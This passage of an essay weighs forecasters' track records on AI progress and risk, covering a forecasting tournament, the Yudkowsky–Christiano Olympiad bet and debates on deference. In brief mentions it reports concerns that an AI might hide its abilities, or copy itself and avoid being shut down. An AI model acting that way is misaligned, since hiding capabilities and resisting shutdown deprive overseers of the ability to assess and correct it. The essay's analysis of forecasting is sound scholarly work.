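By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and specialists had both underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. Three questions concerned the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Superforecasters had given the results that occurred probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% respectively,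 and specialists had given them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. In July 2025, an AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%.

Experts did better than superforecasters on AI by the surprise test, since on average they gave these four results about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did. But experts overestimated progress in green technology. They forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the real figure was 0.01 million. Experts may expect fast progress in whatever field they study, and this expectation happened to be right for AI.

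The two groups were almost equally accurate over all the resolved questions. Individual members of both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule. These results are another reason to take Kurzweil's hardware curves more seriously than his stories about the future.

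Accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with how worried forecasters were about extinction. This is the tournament's most important result for judging the early advocates and critics, because it means that being right about benchmarks gives little reason to trust someone's forecasts of catastrophe. The test was small, though, with 38 questions over about three years, only a few of them about AI.

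In a separate experiment that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, superforecasters also underestimated AI. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), forecasters had given very low probability to the results AI achieved on benchmarks such as MATH. Machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still guessed too low, evidently because their skill at forecasting elections and wars didn't carry over to AI. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the most accurate.

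### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky made one forecast that can be compared directly with these. In late 2021 he was arguing with Paul Christiano about whether AI progress would be sudden. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says Christiano took over Hanson's side of the 2008 debate, though Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Christiano expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky thought this warning might not come in time, because regulation might keep AI out of the economy or an AI might hide its abilities.

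Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on that would be settled soon. They eventually chose whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano recorded his own probability as below 8% and Yudkowsky's as above 16%. He later treated them as 8% and 16%.

Yudkowsky won, and Christiano accepted that he had lost. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's result on 21 July 2025, two days after OpenAI announced its own. Willison (2025) notes that both systems scored 35 out of 42 and solved every problem but the sixth. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four years. That forecast held up better, since problem 6 was the hardest in 2025 by the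 rule he had set.

The victory is one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favor, because he gave it twice the probability that Christiano did. Someone who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight, if this were the only evidence and both had thought hard about the question. If no AI had won, the result would have favored Christiano by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano said it would be reasonable not to update much, because neither of them had considered the question carefully.

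Yudkowsky also thought an AI probably wouldn't win. Another participant in the discussion put the chance at 30%, and one guessed that most people working in deep learning would put it above 16%. Still, Yudkowsky's figure was about twice that of the tournament's specialists and seven times that of its superforecasters, who were forecasting up to a year later.

The bet is weaker evidence about takeoff. Christiano wrote beforehand that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He also wrote that the result would be little evidence of whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had been working on automated proof. By 2025 the largest AI companies were working on automated proof, and their models improved quickly.

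### The people of the 2000s

Apart from Yudkowsky, few of the people who argued about AI in the 2000s took part in any test like these. Kurzweil, Bostrom, Goertzel and Brooks appear in the 2012 dataset, but it records only when they expected AI, and most of those dates are still in the future. Nobody asked Hibbard, Hughes or Lanier for probabilities at the time, so it is now impossible to work out how well calibrated they were.

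The tournament can't substitute for the missing record of the early critics and advocates. Its superforecasters were sceptical about catastrophe, as many early critics were, but they had built their reputations on other subjects and were writing ten years into the deep learning boom. Their mistakes about benchmarks don't count against Hanson, who never made those forecasts. The early advocates also get no credit for the specialists' more accurate forecasts about AI, even though some of the specialists had read their warnings. The tournament does show that expecting fast progress in AI was a better guide in 2022 than general forecasting skill, and the early advocates had expected fast progress long before then.

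In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried participants put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical ones put it at 0.12%. They worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

The tournament's next group of questions also comes due in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

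## How much weight a past record should carry

People have to decide whom to believe before such questions are settled. Most will partly defer to others, which means moving their credence (the probability they assign to a claim) towards another person's because of who that person is, apart from the arguments. A good record is an obvious reason to defer to someone. The debate over how strong a reason it is has mostly been about Yudkowsky.

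### Garfinkel's case

In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that AI was almost certain to kill everyone and that people could at best "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, thought the essay frightened readers mainly because of who had written it, since it contained few new arguments. That June, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel argued that people should read Yudkowsky's arguments but give his estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who had thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high.

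Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's mistakes begins with the missed dates for nanotechnology and AI. Most of the others are about overconfidence. In the 2008 debate, Hanson asked about economic output rising by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky answered that this sounded right only for the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology, and suggested two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before that. Garfinkel thought even the milder version needed very strong evidence, which Yudkowsky didn't have. Yudkowsky also argued that the design of a mind can't be very complicated, because a person's genome takes up less than a gigabyte. Garfinkel was willing to accept that a fairly short program could match a person, but replied that it might still need a huge amount of computing power. This objection has held up, since the code that defines a language model is short but training one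 takes a data centre.

Yudkowsky recalled that in the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%. Garfinkel thought the arguments of that time had too many gaps to support such a figure, especially since they usually started from the assumption of a sudden takeoff. He also criticised Yudkowsky's later use of coherence arguments, according to which an agent must act as if it were maximising some measure of value or its choices will defeat its own purposes. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, had objected that one can always invent a measure that fits what an agent does, so the arguments are little help in predicting how an AI will behave. Garfinkel added that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had not publicly taken these mistakes into account.

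Garfinkel called his own examples "cherry-picked", said that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky, and put the chance that he would end up wanting to correct something at about 50%. After a long discussion, he did want to make corrections. He wrote that he hadn't properly defended his central claim and might drop the example about coherence. He still thought that Yudkowsky had held some dramatic and overconfident belief about technology at each stage of his career. One commenter objected that the two clearest examples both came from the same early stage.

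Garfinkel defended his use of the nanotechnology forecast, which some readers compared to a bad school essay. He argued that few young people decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about ten years and then found an organisation to prevent it. He thought the old belief resembled the current one closely enough to be relevant. The old belief is relevant, but it is one case, and there is now much better evidence about AI than there ever was about nanotechnology.

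### Ngo's reply

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that Yudkowsky was often overconfident and that many people deferred to him too much, but called Garfinkel's conclusion "transparently false". He thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, because there are far too many to examine them all. He argued that very few people found the important arguments about AI risk before they were widely known, and that hindsight makes this look easier than it was. Someone who points in the right direction is therefore still useful for deciding what to examine, even if they are overconfident.

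Ngo also thought Garfinkel's method favoured people who had said nothing, since a researcher who made no bold forecast in 2001 couldn't be wrong in 2010. He wrote that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for people working on a new subject.

Calibration, meaning how well someone's probabilities match how often things happen, can also mislead because one person may report what their own model of the world implies, while another adjusts for the chance that other people are right. The adjusted figure will usually be better calibrated. But if everyone defers to people who are themselves deferring, they repeat the same opinion without adding anything to it.

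Ngo therefore wanted people to correct Yudkowsky's whole worldview for overconfidence and then give the corrected version a good deal of influence. He later used an example about university applications to explain why they should treat the worldview as a whole. Suppose one adviser thinks a student will probably get in but will regret going, and another thinks she has almost no chance but would be happy there. If she averages their answers to each question, she will conclude that she has a fair chance of a fairly good result and should apply, even though both advisers would tell her not to put much effort into it.

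Garfinkel answered that unusually original thinkers don't always have unusually trustworthy probability estimates. His readers already took AI risk seriously. They needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was nearer 5% or 99%, and originality doesn't settle that. He pointed out that the first person to take a theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. A pioneer may be attached to the theory, or may have adopted it early by being more confident than the evidence allowed. Someone who moves towards the pioneer's view later has at least shown a willingness to change their mind. Garfinkel's example was Karnofsky, who was publicly dismissive of the Institute's worries, came to share many of them, and wrote an analysis of why he had been slow.

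Garfinkel was right about probabilities, and Ngo was right about what to read. Ngo's point about silence is a problem for any list of mistakes, including those in earlier sections. The surprise test helps a little, because one can ask what a cautious researcher's followers would have expected even if the researcher never made a forecast. In 2001 they would have been right to expect no superhuman AI by 2010, but few would have expected the AI of 2022.

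### A factor of two or of ten thousand

Ngo used an example to argue that the exact amount of deference rarely matters much. Shah had asked whether there should be an organisation devoted to solving Yudkowsky's health problems, so that he could work more. Ngo assumed that its value depended mainly on whether a few of Yudkowsky's key claims were true, and that Yudkowsky gave them a probability of 0.9 while everyone else gave them 0.1. Someone who thinks Yudkowsky is twice as confident as he should be would halve his figure to 0.45. If that person then gives the corrected view 30% of the weight and everyone else 70%, the estimate is

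0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205.

So the estimate rises from 0.1 to about 0.2. Ngo thought a factor of two would rarely change a grant decision in a field as uncertain as AI safety.

The result depends heavily on the 30% weight, which he and Garfinkel disagreed about. With a weight of 5%, the estimate would be only about 0.12, and Yudkowsky's opinion would hardly affect it.

Shah had a different objection, that some decisions depend on much larger differences. Work to stop a pandemic from causing extinction keeps more than half its value if the chance that AI kills everyone is below 50%, but loses nearly all of it if the chance is 99.99%, because the work then matters in only one possible future out of 10,000. Shah also guessed that Yudkowsky would give a typical set of safety papers less than a 1% chance of helping a newcomer become an effective researcher, while he himself would say more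 than 50%. He also thought Ngo's method of valuing an organisation was wrong, because people don't compare two charities only by how likely each one's supporters are to be right. If both groups are right, one charity may still do a hundred times as much good as the other.

The 99.99% figure was second-hand and apparently assumed no "miracles", meaning no ways in which Yudkowsky was too pessimistic. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was about 95%. At that probability, the work on pandemics would still lose 95% of its value.

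But these huge differences appear only when somebody adopts one view completely. Someone who gives 30% weight to Yudkowsky's 99.99% and 70% weight to an estimate of 50% ends up with about a 35% chance that AI doesn't kill everyone, so the pandemic work loses 30% of the value it had at 50%. Shah's examples therefore apply to people who adopt Yudkowsky's view completely, who were the readers Garfinkel was worried about.

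Ngo eventually proposed that people divide their money and time among worldviews and spend each share on whatever is most important according to that worldview. Shah found this reasonable but pointed out that the size of each share still matters, since raising one from 10% to 20% doubles the number of newcomers sent to work on that view's research. Ngo put his own credence in Yudkowsky's worldview at 15% or 20%.

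Somebody still has to choose these numbers, and a past record is one of the few things to base them on. Ngo wanted to judge people by how well their past advice would have worked. He imagined a version of Kurzweil who correctly saw that computing power drives AI but gave useless advice because he believed individuals could change nothing. Shah agreed that past advice was the better guide in principle. He gave it 7 out of 10 for how well it predicts the value of future advice, and gave past beliefs 3. But for how easy each is to judge, he gave past advice 1 and past beliefs 5.

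### Why Matthews changed his mind

In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Dylan Matthews describes coming to trust a whole community he had once doubted. In 2015, as a Vox journalist, he went to an effective altruism conference and found that most people wanted to talk about AI. He wrote that a movement able to help the world's poorest people was being distracted by a technology that didn't exist. The people he met there included Amanda Askell, who now shapes Claude's character; Chris Olah, who helped found both Anthropic and the study of neural networks' inner workings; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety group Redwood Research.

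Matthews now thinks he was clearly wrong. He had assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He learned that such groups were worse at prediction than he had thought, or less interested in it. He also admits he was prejudiced against anything that sounded like futurism.

He credits the people he met only with being open to the idea that AI would improve quickly and change society. They disagreed with one another about the dangers, and Askell and Shlegeris had not yet moved to AI safety full-time. He still thinks economic growth of 30% a year is unlikely, but he would now listen to the argument for it, which he once would have dismissed.

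Matthews's evidence that this community is good at forecasting includes several recent successes. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford made very accurate predictions about AI in 2025, though they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, projected in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would be $520 billion in 2026. When Matthews wrote in April, the total was on track to reach $650 billion to $700 billion.

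Matthews isn't a neutral judge, since he now works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has funded much of the work he used to doubt. He also picked successful forecasters out of a large group. If each of twenty forecasters had a 10% chance of an excellent year by luck alone, the chance that at least one would have such a year is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. He does mention the extropians as a counterexample, since their technological forecasts from the 1990s did badly.

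Several readers replied that being right about AI's importance is different from being right about what to do. One admitted he had thought AI would come to nothing, and called the community's success on this a huge reason to change his mind. But he couldn't name a breakthrough in controlling AI from MIRI's 25 years of work. He also suspected companies would have studied the insides of their models anyway, because customers don't want a product nobody understands. Another reader thought the stronger criticism was that the community had helped start the race between AI companies.

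The community's defenders pointed to government safety institutes, independent evaluators and hundreds of newly trained researchers. These are useful steps towards safety, but nobody has yet shown how much safer they make anyone. One defender added that AI had not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one. If so, the community's remedies have no track record yet, and Matthews's trust has to rest on the community's forecasts of progress.

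### People, claims and baselines

Garfinkel, Ngo and Matthews hardly disagree about what happened. They reach different verdicts because they judged different people, compared those people with different groups and counted different claims.

Garfinkel judged Yudkowsky by a selection of his mistakes and compared him with other safety researchers in 2022. Those researchers also thought AI was dangerous, so Yudkowsky got no credit for thinking so. Ngo judged Yudkowsky by his ideas and compared them with what other people would probably have come up with in his place. In that comparison, the dates he got wrong hardly matter. Matthews judged a community by its broadest claim and compared it with himself and with mainstream institutions in 2015. Almost anyone at the conference would have done well in that comparison, including people whose detailed forecasts contradicted one another.

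The choice of baseline can also change a verdict without anyone noticing. 1a3orn compared Yudkowsky with Hanson and found Hanson slightly ahead, but either man would have easily beaten Hofstadter on whether AI would arrive this century. Mock and Marcus judged the advocates by the effects of their warnings rather than by whether the warnings were accurate.

Garfinkel's baseline is the right one for choosing between safety researchers' estimates of risk. Matthews's is better for deciding whether to ignore the whole subject, but it can't show that the most alarmed researchers deserve more trust than the others, because they all shared the claim that he counts as a success.

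### One success or three

A long list of successes can also be weaker evidence than it looks. For example, forecaster A might give each of three events a probability of 0.7, and forecaster B might give each 0.4. If all three happen and the events are independent, A's probability for that result was 0.7³ = 0.343 and B's was 0.4³ = 0.064, so the record favours A by about 5.4 to 1.

If all three events instead followed from a single fact, they would either all happen or all fail to happen. Suppose A gave the result a probability of 0.7 and B gave it 0.4. The record would then favour A by only 1.75 to 1, the same as for one event. Someone who had thought A and B equally likely to have the better view of the world should now put the probability that A does at about 64%, compared with 84% if the events had been independent.

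Most real cases fall in between. If both forecasters thought the later events would be more likely once the earlier ones happened, with A's probability rising to 0.9 and B's to 0.8, the ratio would be (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9)/(0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8), or about 2.2 to 1.

Many of these claims depended on one fact: large neural networks work extremely well when they learn from enough data. That fact explains why Hanson was right on several points in the 2008 debate, and why Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, brain emulation and general systems. It is also why Lanier's argument about brittle software, Kapor's about books and Allen's about understanding the brain failed. Guessing it in 2008 would have been enough to get nearly all of these questions right, while people who missed it would have been wrong about many of them even if their judgement was otherwise good.

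Several correct forecasts carry less weight if they all depended on the same development, and the tournament shows how much less. Dividing the specialists' probability for each of the four AI results by the superforecasters', using the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, and multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour. But if whatever won the Olympiad gold medal would also have produced the three benchmark results, only the ratio for the medal counts, and that is 8.6 to 2.3, or about 3.7 to 1. The forecasts that impressed Matthews have the same weakness, since Cotra, Wildeford and Aschenbrenner all expected large networks to keep improving.

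Mistakes can be correlated too. Garfinkel lists as separate mistakes Yudkowsky's forecast that his own team would build AI and his confidence in 2008 that a small team could do so with little computing power. Both came from the belief that AI needed a few deep insights more than hardware. Counting them twice is unfair to Yudkowsky in the same way that counting Hanson's successes three times is generous.

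The same reasoning applies to people who agree with one another. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject, but argues in *The problem of graceful deference* (2025) that deference to him led a whole field to put too much into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build AGI. Benson-Tilsen wishes that in 2016, when people asked why he was working on decision theory, he had said that it was mainly because Yudkowsky was. If ten people believe something because one person does, listeners need to know this to count it as one opinion rather than ten.

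### Whether skill carries over

Some of the people in this history were good at one subject and bad at another. Kurzweil did better on computing than on biology, Lanier on nanotechnology than on software, Hibbard on who would own AI than on how to make it safe, and Yudkowsky on flawed goals than on dates. The superforecasters had similar trouble moving from elections to AI.

This report covers too few people to measure how strongly skill in one subject goes with skill in another, and vague claims make this harder. But these examples are a reason to ask advisers for a record in the particular subject they are advising on.

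The cryptographer Wei Dai made a similar point in reply to Benson-Tilsen. Dai thought Yudkowsky had made several strategic errors. Yudkowsky had aimed to win by building the technology first, without worrying enough that this would inspire others to try. He had thought a small team could win such a race even while taking extra care over safety. He had also concentrated too much on one kind of AI catastrophe. Dai said these had looked like mistakes at the time and that he had argued against them.

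Dai suggested that explaining a danger and choosing what to do about it take different skills. He thought Yudkowsky was good at explaining the danger, but that people wrongly deferred to him on how to respond. Benson-Tilsen disagreed. He considered the explanations strong evidence of strategic ability, and thought Yudkowsky's writing had done more than anyone else's to make a political solution possible. The history of the companies supports Dai, because Yudkowsky foresaw a race but planned in 2001 to enter it himself.

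### From progress to catastrophe

The most important forecast is the probability that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, which is roughly the chance that such AI arrives multiplied by the chance that it then causes one. A good record of predicting AI progress earns someone some trust only for the first number, because the second depends on the AIs' goals, how much power people give them, and how well governments and companies respond.

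*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports forecasts from 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptical group gave a median probability of 90% that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important areas by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. Their median probabilities of an existential catastrophe by then were 0.12% and 20%. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives a rough chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives, about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group. The calculation is rough because it combines medians, but it suggests that proving to the sceptics that powerful AI was coming would hardly have changed their estimate of the risk.

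One of the best questions the participants found for 2030 was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Questions about economic effects and many kinds of AI progress would close even less of it.

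The worried group and the sceptics disagreed partly about how soon AI would become powerful enough to cause very bad outcomes. The worried group's median date for AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of such outcomes over the next thousand years were similar, at 40% and 30%. If AI keeps improving much faster than the sceptics expect, they will have a reason to think some of that risk will come sooner. A record of expecting fast progress therefore deserves some weight, even though benchmark results alone didn't show whose extinction estimates to trust.

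The groups also disagreed about how to reason. The worried participants were more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. The early advocates' claims about AI behaviour are the part of their record most useful to this dispute, because they came from such arguments before there was anything to test. Those arguments have a mixed record, and none has yet been tested on an AI that could defeat everyone trying to stop it. The largest estimates of catastrophe depend on what such an AI would do.
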